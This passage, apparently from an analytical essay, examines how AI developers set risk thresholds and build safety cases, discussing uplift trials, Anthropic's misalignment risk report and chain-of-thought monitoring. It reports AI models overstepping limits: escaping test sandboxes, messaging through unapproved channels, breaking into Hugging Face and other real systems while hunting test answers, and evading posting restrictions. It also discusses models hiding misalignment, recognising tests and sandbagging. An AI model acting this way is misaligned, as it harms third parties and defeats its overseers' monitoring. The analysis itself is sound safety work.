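In the same trial, about 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The figure is self-reported by people answering test questions, so it can't replace a measured rate of blocked attacks, but it is a reason to doubt a developer's assumption that its safeguards stop nearly everything.

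### Why laboratory success is only one step

Even if a new trial found that models made novices five times as likely to succeed in the laboratory, the yearly risk of an epidemic would not necessarily rise fivefold. Somebody must first want to cause one, then obtain materials and equipment, produce the pathogen, release it effectively and avoid being caught. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and had participants practise separate tasks instead of completing one continuous project.

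In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and experts how the results of a repeat trial would change their estimates of the yearly risk of a major human-caused outbreak. If success rates were 25% with models and 5% without, the median respondent would raise the estimate from 0.3% to 0.7%, a little more than double. The risk would rise fivefold if every outbreak depended on novices' laboratory skill and nothing else changed. But much of the risk doesn't depend on what novices can do, because the study's definition of an outbreak included laboratory accidents, and skilled people could also cause one deliberately.

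*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, combines two of the steps using historical cases and expert estimates. In its model, AI raises the share of science graduates who can make a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points and enables them to plan a worrying attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which adds 12,000 expected deaths per year. Six specialists and five forecasters who reviewed the report gave similar median estimates, but the uncertainty was high.

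A trial could measure the 10 percentage points in that calculation, but not the number of people who would use the skill to kill, which affects the result just as much. Even a much larger version of Hong and colleagues' trial would therefore leave a developer dependent on expert judgement.

The trial also gave researchers a rare chance to check such judgement. Before the results came out, the median respondent to Parry and colleagues' survey predicted success rates of 12% without models and 27% with them. Virologists were the least accurate, predicting 30% and 40%, while the generalist forecasters predicted 8% and 16%. The groups were small, so the ranking is tentative, but a developer that surveyed only virologists might have set its threshold too low. When 65 of the respondents returned and learned the results, their median estimate of outbreak risk fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%.

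### Numbers or words?

Because these estimates are so uncertain, a developer might prefer to define a threshold in words, such as the point at which a model "significantly helps a novice" make a weapon. That description still makes sense after a benchmark becomes too easy, and evaluators can consider evidence that a single score leaves out, such as how far people got before they failed. It also avoids presenting a guess as a measurement.

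The disadvantage is that someone still has to decide what "significantly" means, and may do so after seeing the results. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that the AI company Reflection ran before releasing its Beam model. The trial tested whether Beam helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than a rival model, Kimi K3, did. Nobody carried out the plans. Citing the small sample and one extreme result, Reflection wrote that it could conclude only that neither model offered "material" uplift. But a small, noisy trial is weak evidence that uplift is absent, because it could easily miss a large effect. A comparison between two models also can't show how much either one helps beyond what the internet already offers.

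In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), a team from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, had 527 non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks in fictional scenarios. Some used an unreleased model from the start, some had only ordinary internet search, and others wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Experts graded the plans without knowing which people had used the model. The team had decided before the trial that an improvement would count as material only if it was statistically significant and equal to at least 10% of the grading scale, both for new plans and for revised ones.

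Only the radiological plans met this definition. Amazon then trained the model to resist those requests, updated its filters and repeated the test, and the model no longer crossed the threshold. This comes closer to a working pairing than the surveys do, because Amazon used the same measurement to trigger the mitigations and to check whether they were enough.

Gupta and colleagues also checked whether the model gave expert-level instruction, which they defined as at least 10% of the rated material reaching that standard. The model met this definition in all four areas, with shares from 19% to 69%. A policy with a threshold of "expert-level instruction" would therefore have required stronger protections for all four types of weapon, while one based on material uplift required them for only one. Both results rest on experts' opinions of plans that nobody carried out. The 10% improvement is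 also a share of a grading scale, with no established connection to the yearly chance of an attack.

A precise threshold can be arbitrary, but outsiders can see what the developer chose and challenge it. If the threshold is described only in words, they may not know what they are disagreeing with. In their study of cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues add that a developer who never estimates risk cannot justify claiming that its mitigations are sufficient.

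In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argue that limits on risk are more principled than limits on capability, because risk is what people care about, but much harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommend that companies set a limit on risk, use it to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds for decisions. If estimates of risk become more reliable, companies could give them a more direct role.

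The evidence so far supports this division of labour. Amazon could apply a numerical rule to graded plans and get a clear answer, whereas experts' estimates of total risk can differ by a factor of ten or more. Those estimates are useful for deciding roughly where to set a threshold and how much safety margin to add, but they are too uncertain to justify releasing a model just because its estimated risk is 0.9% and the limit is 1%.

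### Who should set the tolerance?

Experts can estimate that, even with safeguards, AI would add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, or at least 100 expected deaths per year. Deciding whether the benefits of AI justify that risk is a value judgment, and a virologist has no more authority to make it than anyone else.

At present, the companies largely set the thresholds themselves. They know their models best and can change a threshold quickly when a test becomes outdated. But a company earns money from releasing a model, while most of the people who would die in an epidemic have no say in the company's decisions. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung think regulators are the most appropriate ones to define limits on risk, as do Campos and colleagues. However, even a democratic government answers only to its own citizens, and a pathogen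 released in one country could kill people in many others.

A regulator would also have to decide whose estimates count. In Parry and colleagues' first survey, the middle half of the estimates of yearly outbreak risk ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. If the limit on total risk were 0.1% per year, a forecaster at the bottom of that range would put the current risk at a twentieth of the limit, and one at the top would put it at ten times the limit. A developer could therefore meet almost any limit by choosing the right experts, unless the limit came with a rule for estimating the risk, including which experts to ask and whether to use their median or a more cautious figure.

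## How does a developer build the safety case?

Under each pairing, a developer has to make an inability argument if the model is below the capability threshold and a safeguards argument if it is above.

These two belong to a larger family. In *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sorted the possible arguments into four types:

- **Inability:** the AI system can't cause a catastrophe.
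- **Control:** it might be able to, but the measures around it are strong enough to prevent one.
- **Trustworthiness:** it could cause a catastrophe despite those measures, but it reliably behaves as its developers intend.
- **Deference:** AI advisers that have earned credibility judge the system to be safe. Developers would need this argument only if AI became much more powerful.

A safeguards argument is a control argument in which the adversary is a user. In other control arguments, the adversary is the model, which might work against its developer.

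A developer can combine several types of argument in one safety case. A chatbot might know too little biology to help anyone make a weapon but be good enough at hacking to need safeguards, so its developer would argue inability for the biological risk and control for the hacking risk.

Inability arguments are the simplest, because the developer doesn't have to predict how attackers will respond to its safeguards. But since the burden of proof is on the developer, an inability argument can fail before anyone shows that the model is dangerous. In August 2026, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

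### The inability argument, link by link

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans et al., 2024) sets out a template for arguing that a model is unable to hack (an inability argument), which developers could fill in for their own models. The template uses a notation called Claims Arguments Evidence, in which the writer divides each claim into more specific ones until evidence can support them directly.

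The safety case's top-level claim is that the AI model's hacking abilities do not pose an unacceptable risk. To support this claim, the developer lists risk models, which describe how those abilities could lead to serious harm. For example, the developer might list an unskilled gang that uses the AI model to attempt extortion and an experienced group that uses it to work faster.

The developer can't test these routes directly without attacking real companies, so it chooses proxy tasks that stand in for the difficult steps of each route. For the unskilled gang, one task might be to break into a replica of a company's network. The developer then defines the evaluation settings, such as which tools the model may use, how many attempts it gets and whether a person helps it. The results are the evidence that the rest of the argument depends on.

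The table shows what the developer has to defend at each link.

| Link | What must be true | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| From the top claim to the risk models | The list includes every serious route to harm | Criminals use a route that nobody listed |
| From a risk model to its proxy tasks | A model that fails the task could not help much with the real step | The task is harder than the real step, or requires different skills |
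| From a proxy task to the evaluation setting | Testers gave the model at least as much help as criminals would | Criminals spend more money or build better tools |
| From the setting to the results | The scores reflect what the model can do | Testers made scoring errors, or the model underperformed on purpose |

The developer needs to find only one essential step that neither the criminals nor the model can carry out to rule out a route, but it must rule out every route to defend the top claim. Buhl and colleagues sketched a similar inability argument around capability "red lines" that the model must not cross, and cautioned that even a complete case of this kind might not be sufficient for near-term systems.

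Proxy tasks should be easier than the real steps they represent. If a model can't break into an undefended replica of a company's network, it almost certainly can't break into a well-defended company. If it succeeds, the developer has learned much less, because the model might still be unable to break into the real company. The developer must then find a harder task that the model fails or give up the inability argument.

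The link between the risk model and the proxy task is probably the weakest in the safety case. The experts in Murray, Papadatos and colleagues' survey disagreed about this link, and more testing would not have settled it. Poor elicitation can cause errors just as large, but a developer can reduce them by testing more. It is also hard to prove that the list of routes is complete, although outside experts can suggest additions.

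Proxy tasks also stop being informative as models improve, as Cybench did. Axios quotes Anthropic's admission that its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

### From red-team effort to residual risk

A safeguards argument must show how much risk remains with the safeguards in place. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sketches one for a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help people cause large-scale harm. The developer hires a red team to attack the safeguards and records how much effort it takes to get harmful answers. It then uses this figure to model how many would-be attackers the extra effort would discourage and how much harm the rest could do.

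The following numbers are invented and continue the earlier example of 20 attacks per year, each with a 0.2% chance of success, and a tolerance of 1% per year. Suppose a different criminal group is behind each attack, and each group needs answers to 40 questions that the safeguards are supposed to block. The company measures how many hours its red team spends per answer and asks experts how many of the groups would put in that much work.

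| Red-team hours per answer | Extra work per attack | Groups that would continue | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 20 | about 4% |
| 1 | 40 hours | 12 | about 2.4% |
| 3 | 120 hours | 5 | about 1% |
| 6 | 240 hours | 2 | about 0.4% |

The safeguards meet the tolerance if an attacker needs at least three hours to get each answer. This is equivalent to blocking 75% of attacks, but in a unit a red team can measure. Hours are also a better measure than the share of requests a filter blocks, because they include time spent on repeated attempts.

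The estimate is reliable only if two main assumptions hold. The red team must be at least as skilled and motivated as the criminals, or the measured hours per answer will be too high. The experts must also be right about how much work criminals will tolerate, and there is even less data on that than on the number of attacks. If ten groups, rather than five, would put in 120 hours, the risk at three hours per answer would be 2%, twice the tolerance.

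Safeguards that take six hours to defeat today may take one hour next year, as attackers share what they learn. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues therefore propose that the developer keep measuring this effort after release and recalculate the risk as the effort changes. The developer has to show that it would notice the risk rising and respond before the risk exceeds the limit, not that nobody will ever defeat its safeguards.

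Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues allow one month for this response, an arbitrary placeholder for the time a cautious developer expects to need. In the worked example, the company might release the chatbot when each answer takes six hours and then see that time fall by half an hour per month. It would reach the three-hour limit after six months, so the company would have to start strengthening its safeguards or restricting access after five months.

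A sudden failure would give no such warning. If someone published a method that made the safeguards useless and the company took a month to fix it, one or two attacks would go ahead at full strength in that month, with a combined chance of success of about 0.3%. The total risk for the year would then be about 0.7%, still within the 1% tolerance, but a second such month would use up the rest. This assumes that criminals keep attacking at their usual rate, though they might hurry to use the method before the company fixed the safeguards. The argument also requires that the company can still change its safeguards, so it would not work for a model whose weights the company had published.

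A safeguard's measured strength applies only to the uses of the model that the safeguard covers. Anthropic uses classifiers meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, these classifiers did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. A red team that attacked only the public product would not have found this gap. A safeguards argument therefore needs a separate claim, supported by evidence, that the safeguards are switched on everywhere the model is in use.

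### Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026

The templates show what a safety case might look like. Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, shows how a developer argues about models it has already built. Anthropic doesn't call it a safety case, but it has the same parts. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires such reports.

Anthropic considered three threats: misaligned models, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. It assessed risk as of 15 July 2026, when its most capable models were Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2, which was slightly more capable overall. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from automated research was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

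The most formal argument concerns misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes through the argument step by step. Anthropic worried that a model with broad access to an organisation's systems could use it to make later disasters more likely, for example by altering the results of safety research. It listed eight ways this could happen. Two involve undermining safety research, two involve tampering with code or training data to help future misaligned models, and two involve a model running outside Anthropic's control or unnoticed inside its systems. The last two involve other AI developers and governments.

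Anthropic then divided misalignment into types. It had already observed some misalignment in its models. Any severe misalignment it hadn't observed could be pervasive, meaning that it would show up across a wide range of situations, or context-dependent, meaning that only particular situations would trigger it. For each type, the risk is roughly a product of three factors:

*Risk = chance that the misalignment exists × harm it would lead to × chance that mitigations fail*

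Eight claims support the argument. The last column sorts them by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues' types.

| Claim | Anthropic's confidence | Type of argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models have strong covert capabilities | "Unlikely" | Inability |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment | "Low" | Trustworthiness |
| 3. Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment exists | "Very unlikely" | Trustworthiness |
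| 4. Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment | "Low" | Trustworthiness and inability |
| 5. Mitigations would prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | "Likely" | Control |
| 6. Mitigations would prevent a catastrophe from unknown, pervasive misalignment | "Somewhat likely" | Control |
| 7. The analysis of possible threats is complete enough | "Sufficient" | Supports all the others |
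| 8. Risk from misalignment that someone engineered deliberately | "Low" | Control |

Anthropic used "covert capabilities" to mean a model's ability to intentionally undermine the oversight the company relies on to evaluate and correct it. A model with strong covert capabilities could plan and carry out harmful actions without leaving evidence Anthropic would notice.

Anthropic supported Claim 3 with four sub-claims. First, it had seen no severe, pervasive misalignment in earlier models, which it had trained in similar ways. Second, it had deliberately trained some models to be misaligned, and their bad behaviour was easy to see. Third, a model was unlikely to misbehave after release in a way that had never shown up in training. Fourth, Anthropic's alignment assessments, which test models for bad behaviour, had given severe misalignment many chances to appear. Anthropic judged that the first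 and fourth sub-claims each made such misalignment "unlikely", while the second and third each made it only "somewhat unlikely". It had also become less sure of the second after a hacking incident involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

Anthropic argued for the most important part of Claim 5 in four steps. A misaligned model would probably try to cause harm more than once, some of those attempts would probably happen where Anthropic was monitoring, Anthropic would probably detect at least one, and Anthropic could then probably stop the harm.

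Anthropic named four main limitations:

- Models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.
- Their capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow.
- They might recognise tests more often than it thinks, and so behave better in tests than in real use.
- Some context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects.

Its overall verdict was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was "low". In February, it had rated the same risk "very low".

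### Do the claims support the verdict?

Claim 1 matters most because many of the other claims depend on it. Anthropic repeatedly reasoned that it would have seen signs of a problem if there were one, and that it had seen none. That reasoning fails if a model can hide the signs, a possibility that both the first and third limitations concern. If Anthropic is wrong about covert capabilities, several claims could fail together.

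The LessWrong post calls one of the four sub-claims behind Claim 3 weak, but considers "very unlikely" reasonable given all four together. Several weak pieces of evidence can support a strong conclusion, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being severely misaligned before any testing, and Anthropic has four checks that would each miss the problem a third of the time. If the checks are independent, a model that passes all four has only about a 0.3% chance of being misaligned. But if there is a 10% chance that a misaligned model could hide from all the checks at once, the figure is about 2.7%, roughly nine times as high. Anthropic's four sub-claims all rely to some extent on misalignment being visible, so they resemble the second case more than the first.

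Claim 5 has a related problem, because several likely steps can lead to an unlikely conclusion. If each of the four steps has an 80% chance of holding given the ones before it, all four hold only 41% of the time. At 90% per step, they all hold 66% of the time. These figures slightly understate the chance that the conclusion is true, since Anthropic might also catch a model that tried only once, but each step still has to be well above "likely" for the conclusion to be "likely".

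Confidence words are also hard to compare with a tolerance. One reader might take "very unlikely" in Claim 3 to mean 5% and "somewhat likely" in Claim 6 to mean 60%. The chance that a model is pervasively misaligned and the mitigations fail would then be 5% × 40% = 2%. Another reader might take them to mean 1% and 70%, which gives 1% × 30% = 0.3%. If the tolerance were 1%, the two readers would reach opposite conclusions from the same words. The true risk should be lower than either figure, because not every misaligned model would cause a catastrophe, but the LessWrong post found no estimate of that probability for pervasive misalignment.

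Claim 2 had a more practical gap. Anthropic acknowledged in its report that it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of an incident that was probably the most relevant new evidence about known misalignment. AISI had described the incident on 4 August, ten days before Anthropic published the report. Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of a hacking test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) recounts that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The behaviour may not be typical of ordinary use, because AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and the safeguards that Anthropic uses on its general-release models were off.

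Other incidents partly test the monitoring steps in Claim 5. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, from January. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

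Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, which suggests that such incidents are rare. But Anthropic might not detect one quickly, since the fourth incident took about seven months to find even though the models had no apparent reason to hide what they were doing.

Claim 7 is the hardest to evaluate. Anthropic argued that it had thought carefully about how misalignment could cause a catastrophe and that its eight pathways covered the ways it could think of. The LessWrong post calls this unsatisfying. However, the list of threats in any risk assessment has to end somewhere, and by publishing its list, Anthropic let outsiders propose additions.

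Together, the claims make "low" a reasonable judgement of the risk from models that probably lacked the skill to cause a catastrophe unnoticed. They don't establish that the risk was below any particular number, and they would support the same judgement much less well for a model with stronger covert capabilities. There is no accepted control indicator for whether a model has hidden aims, so Anthropic relied on its models' trustworthiness more than a pairing of risk indicators with mitigation thresholds allows for.

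The document's openness makes these criticisms possible. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed how much the company had revealed, including alarming facts it didn't have to disclose. He would have expected mistakes at least as bad as these.

### When a safety case expires

A safety case is valid only for the system it describes. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a 2026 paper on the foundations of AI safety cases, notes that in other safety-critical industries the safety case is a "through-life" document, which engineers start when development begins and maintain until they retire the system. An AI developer has to revise its case more often, because the model, its users and the available evidence can all change within weeks.

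The safety case should therefore specify which changes would leave it valid. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) covered Claude Opus 4.1 but not Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, which the company released later that year. Similarly, Anthropic released Opus 5 after the August 2026 report's 15 July cut-off, so readers could not assume that the report's verdict applied to that model.

Different changes undermine different parts of the argument:

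- **New tools:** the developer has to repeat the tests behind its inability argument, and a safeguards argument may need stronger protections too. If a new tool doubled each attack's chance of success in the worked example, the yearly risk at three red-team hours per answer would rise from 1% to 2%.
- **Wider access:** opening a paid service to free users might double the number of criminal groups that try to use it, from 20 to 40. The risk would again double to 2%, although neither the model nor its safeguards had changed.
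- **Further training:** this can add capabilities or weaken a model's refusals, so the developer has to test both again.
- **Longer memory:** Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* warns that misalignment could spread while a model is in use, and that the risk will grow if developers give models lasting memory, let them share more context or let them keep learning. A test that starts each session afresh might miss a problem that develops over many sessions.

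The case can also stop being valid even if the product hasn't changed. Criminals may get better at defeating the safeguards, or researchers may discover that a test was unreliable. The fourth hacking incident took place in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August, so its February verdict of "very low" was based on an incomplete record.

*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) proposes a partly automated system for managing these revisions. The method comes from self-driving cars, whose makers can attach measurable "safety performance indicators" to the claims in a safety case. When an indicator leaves its permitted range, the developer can see which claim is in doubt and which conclusions depend on it. The paper demonstrates the method on Goemans and colleagues' hacking template.

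In the red-team example, the company could link its claim about the safeguards to the number of hours per answer, and set an alert at three and a half hours. It could use the number of new users to trigger a review of the claim about how many criminals will try. This would work well for claims backed by numbers, but it would do little for Anthropic's claim that its list of threats is sufficient, because nobody can continuously measure what a list leaves out. People would still have to review such claims on a fixed schedule and after every serious incident.

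Both kinds of trigger have led Anthropic to revise its own assessments. The company published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) in April because of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. The update still rated the risk as very low, but higher than for previous models. Three days later, Anthropic clarified that its red team had tested only one key component of its monitoring system. By August, after the cybersecurity incidents, the rating had risen to "low".

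After a correction like the one in April, the developer should check every claim that relied on the original statement. If a developer argued that its monitoring would catch a misaligned model, then finds that testers attacked only one part of it, the developer has to lower its confidence in the claim or test the rest. Either is easier if the developer recorded which claims depended on which evidence when it first wrote the case.

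## Why fix the pairing before training begins?

Campos and colleagues want developers to do most of their risk management while they plan a model, before the final training run begins, because some protections take a long time to build and commercial pressure to compromise on safety grows as a release date approaches. They also warn that a model can cause harm during training, before anyone decides whether to release it, which is a further reason to do this work early.

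A developer can fix a pairing before training begins because the pairing is conditional. For example, it can decide that any model scoring 60% or higher on a hacking test needs level 3 security without knowing whether its next model will score 40% or 80%.

### Lead time

Suppose a company needs 12 months to upgrade the security around its model weights and 5 months to train a model. If it starts both on the same day, the model will be ready 7 months before the upgrade. The company must then either wait 7 months or use the model with inadequate protection.

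The gap could be longer in practice, because the weights need protection as soon as they are worth stealing. If they reach that point in month 3 of the training run, the upgrade is still 9 months away, and it will do nothing about a copy stolen before then.

To finish the upgrade and the training run together, the company would have to begin the upgrade 7 months before training, when it can't be sure the model will need it. Starting early can still be cheaper. Suppose the upgrade costs $30 million and each month of delay costs $50 million. Waiting for the finished model's test results costs nothing if the model doesn't need the upgrade, but $630 million if it does. Starting early costs $30 million either way, so it is cheaper on average if there is more than about a 5% chance that the model will need the upgrade. This assumes the company would hold the model back until the upgrade was finished.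 If it would use the model unprotected instead, it avoids the cost of delay and has much less reason to start early.

OpenAI's experience with its Astra model gives some idea of real lead times. According to *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has …* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI had promised in its Preparedness Framework to halt development of any model at the "Critical" level until it had "specified safeguards and security controls standards" strict enough for that level. It had therefore set a capability threshold in advance but left the mitigation threshold for later.

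On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking. Eleven days later, it was still moving research into more secure environments, and much of the work on Astra remained paused. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), meeting the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, confirmed the Critical rating and said the company had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested its protections.

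Those delays lasted weeks, so a company in a hurry can evidently add some monitoring and isolation quickly. Protection against the most capable states, which RAND thought out of reach in 2024, would take much longer. The lead-time argument matters more for mitigations that take longer to build.

But lead time is mainly a reason to choose the mitigation threshold early. A company that built excellent security for all its models would not need to decide in advance whether the danger point was a score of 60% or 65%. Pressure is a stronger reason to fix that number early.

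### Pressure from release dates and rivals

A strict capability threshold costs a company little while the model is only a plan. Once the company has paid for the training run and promised customers a release date, a score just above the threshold could cost it months of sales. Its staff then have a strong motive to look for reasons to think the test overstated the danger. Because these tests are noisy, they will probably find some.

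A model right at the threshold might have a 50% chance of scoring below it on each of four equally reasonable versions of a test. A company that picked one version before training would pass half the time. A company that tried all four afterwards and kept the most favourable result would pass 94% of the time if the results were independent, and somewhat less often if they tended to agree. This can happen without anyone lying. Amazon's team avoided the problem in its study of weapons planning by defining "material" uplift before the trial.

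There is some evidence of such pressure at OpenAI. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), two employees warned top executives about security months before the company's models broke into another firm's systems. The executives replied that tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. This shows that deadlines competed with security, but not that anyone reinterpreted a threshold.

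A dispute in February 2026 came closer to that. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model at the "High" level for hacking, one level below Critical, is supposed to have safeguards against the model misbehaving when staff use it heavily. Nolan recounts that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach that level, and that critics accused OpenAI of leaving those safeguards out. OpenAI answered that it needed them only when high hacking ability occurred "in conjunction with" the ability to work alone for long periods, which this model had not demonstrated. The company may have meant this all along, but outsiders couldn't easily tell, because the wording was open to dispute and the argument began only after the model existed. Setting a rule before training does little good if its wording leaves the important decisions until later.

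A company can also write competitive pressure into the rule itself. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI decided this in advance, and everyone could at least read the policy and object. But early planning can't remove the underlying problem. Competition gives companies little incentive to impose safety controls unilaterally, as Justin Cappos says in NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong*, and this is as true during planning as it is the week before a release.

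Companies do sometimes keep to thresholds they set in advance. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI slowed Astra's development because its existing framework required it to. However, OpenAI announced the slowdown less than three weeks after admitting that its models had hacked another company, so it is hard to know how much the framework influenced the decision.

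### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The hacking took place in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing several models' cybersecurity skills in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the restrictions, exchanged messages through unapproved channels, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They then broke into the model-sharing website Hugging Face.

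The models were mostly looking for answers to the test. It contained 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the models discussed with one another, which suggests the models kept looking for a way to win when they should have given up.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's security software flagged unusual activity on 19 July, and the company connected the two events the next day. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the intrusion. OpenAI said Astra was not involved.

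A rule that applied only at release would never have covered the research model. Europe's AI rules may not cover it either, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

OpenAI already had a way to catch this kind of behaviour, called chain-of-thought monitoring. Its models write out their reasoning as they work, and automated monitors search that reasoning for signs of misconduct. The monitors covered many training runs and most of the staff's use of models for programming, but not these hacking tests. The tests also had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products, because the company wanted to measure what the models could do. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said the monitoring was missing because OpenAI had underestimated the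 model.

OpenAI believes that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because the company has since improved its monitoring using lessons from the incident.

OpenAI had also missed a much earlier warning. In late May, one of its teams saw a model using an improvised message board and models reaching the internet without permission. When the models' activity caused an outage in early July, the people leading the response did not understand the significance of those messages. They repaired the system, and the tests resumed.

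OpenAI has since required chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had recently released, uses tools in testing or in reinforcement learning, where models learn by trial and error. For Astra, the requirement covers all tool use. After the most severe alerts, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they should pause the activity. The monitoring needs roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. OpenAI also isolated its test environments more strictly and began to set clearer rules for who must respond to a warning and who can stop or restart a run. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) adds that the company is introducing safeguards earlier in development.

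The new monitoring requirement is close to a pairing. Once a model reaches a certain capability, OpenAI must have a certain protection in place, whether or not it plans to release the model. But the mitigation threshold is incomplete, because it sets a time limit for responding to alerts but no minimum share of dangerous behaviour that the monitors must catch.

### Would advance planning have prevented it?

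The monitors already existed, so lead time was not the main obstacle. If OpenAI had decided before training to require monitoring of all tool use by models above a certain level, it would have had a good chance of stopping the models in time.

But OpenAI would also have had to recognise that the model was above that level. Developers normally find this out by testing, and here the models did the damage during the tests. The protections around a test therefore have to match what the model might be able to do, since nobody has measured it yet. For example, a developer could treat every new model as if it had crossed the next threshold until tests show that it hasn't. It would need to adopt that rule before training, because the first tests take place during training.

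Testers can't switch on every safeguard, because they would then measure the safeguards instead of the model. Isolation and monitoring can leave the model free to attempt the task, so they suit testing better than filters that block dangerous requests.

A written threshold alone would probably not have been enough. OpenAI had defined Critical hacking ability well before the incident, and several experts told Nolan that the research model seemed to meet the definition. One of them, the founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, also saw how the company could dispute this, because the definition mentions unknown flaws "of all severity levels" and it was unclear whether the flaws the model exploited would qualify. The missed warning in May was a different sort of failure. Staff saw models breaking out of their restrictions, and nobody stopped the tests. A better capability threshold would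 not have helped unless it came with instructions for anyone who saw a breakout.

Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research published an independent analysis, but Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which excludes the warning in May. One incident also isn't enough to show how often early planning would prevent harm. The incident was not isolated, though. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026) describes how OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and British government researchers disclosed that models had tried to cheat on hacking tests.

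### Dividing the work

Campos and colleagues don't expect a developer to finish everything before training. They divide the work according to whether it requires the model.

| Part of the pairing | During planning | Once there is a model to test |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance | Set it | Keep residual risk below it |
| Risk models | Build them from known risks | Add any new risks that red teams discover |
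| Capability threshold | Choose the test and the score | Measure the model repeatedly |
| Mitigation threshold | Set the required level and start building protections | Check that the protections reach it |

The tolerance depends on how much harm society will accept, not on any particular model. Most of a risk model concerns attackers, their targets and the steps between them, which researchers can study in advance. The developer can also forecast roughly which thresholds the new model will cross, and so decide which protections to build first.

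Measurement has to wait until training is under way. Campos and colleagues want developers to repeat their tests each time the effective computing power used in training has grown by a set amount, and also at fixed time intervals to catch gains from better prompting and tools.

Open-ended red-teaming, in which testers explore the model without a fixed list of dangers to find anything the planners missed, has to wait too. Campos and colleagues give the example of models that can read very long documents. A risk model for biological weapons might assume that the danger comes from what a model learned in training. If a user can instead give the model many scientific papers and ask for help with them, removing dangerous material from the training data offers much less protection than the planners thought.

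Campos and colleagues say that after a discovery like this, the developer should update its risk models and, where necessary, both thresholds. They don't include the risk tolerance in this update, which is sensible because a new route to harm doesn't change how much risk is acceptable.

### Objections to deciding early

Planners can't set a threshold for a danger they haven't thought of. In 2026, OpenAI gave some staff a model designed to work alone for long periods, and it misbehaved in ways the company's tests had not covered. In one case, it was told to post its results only on the company's messaging system, but it spent an hour finding a way past its restrictions and posted them on a public website. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and later restored limited access. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), no fixed set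 of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

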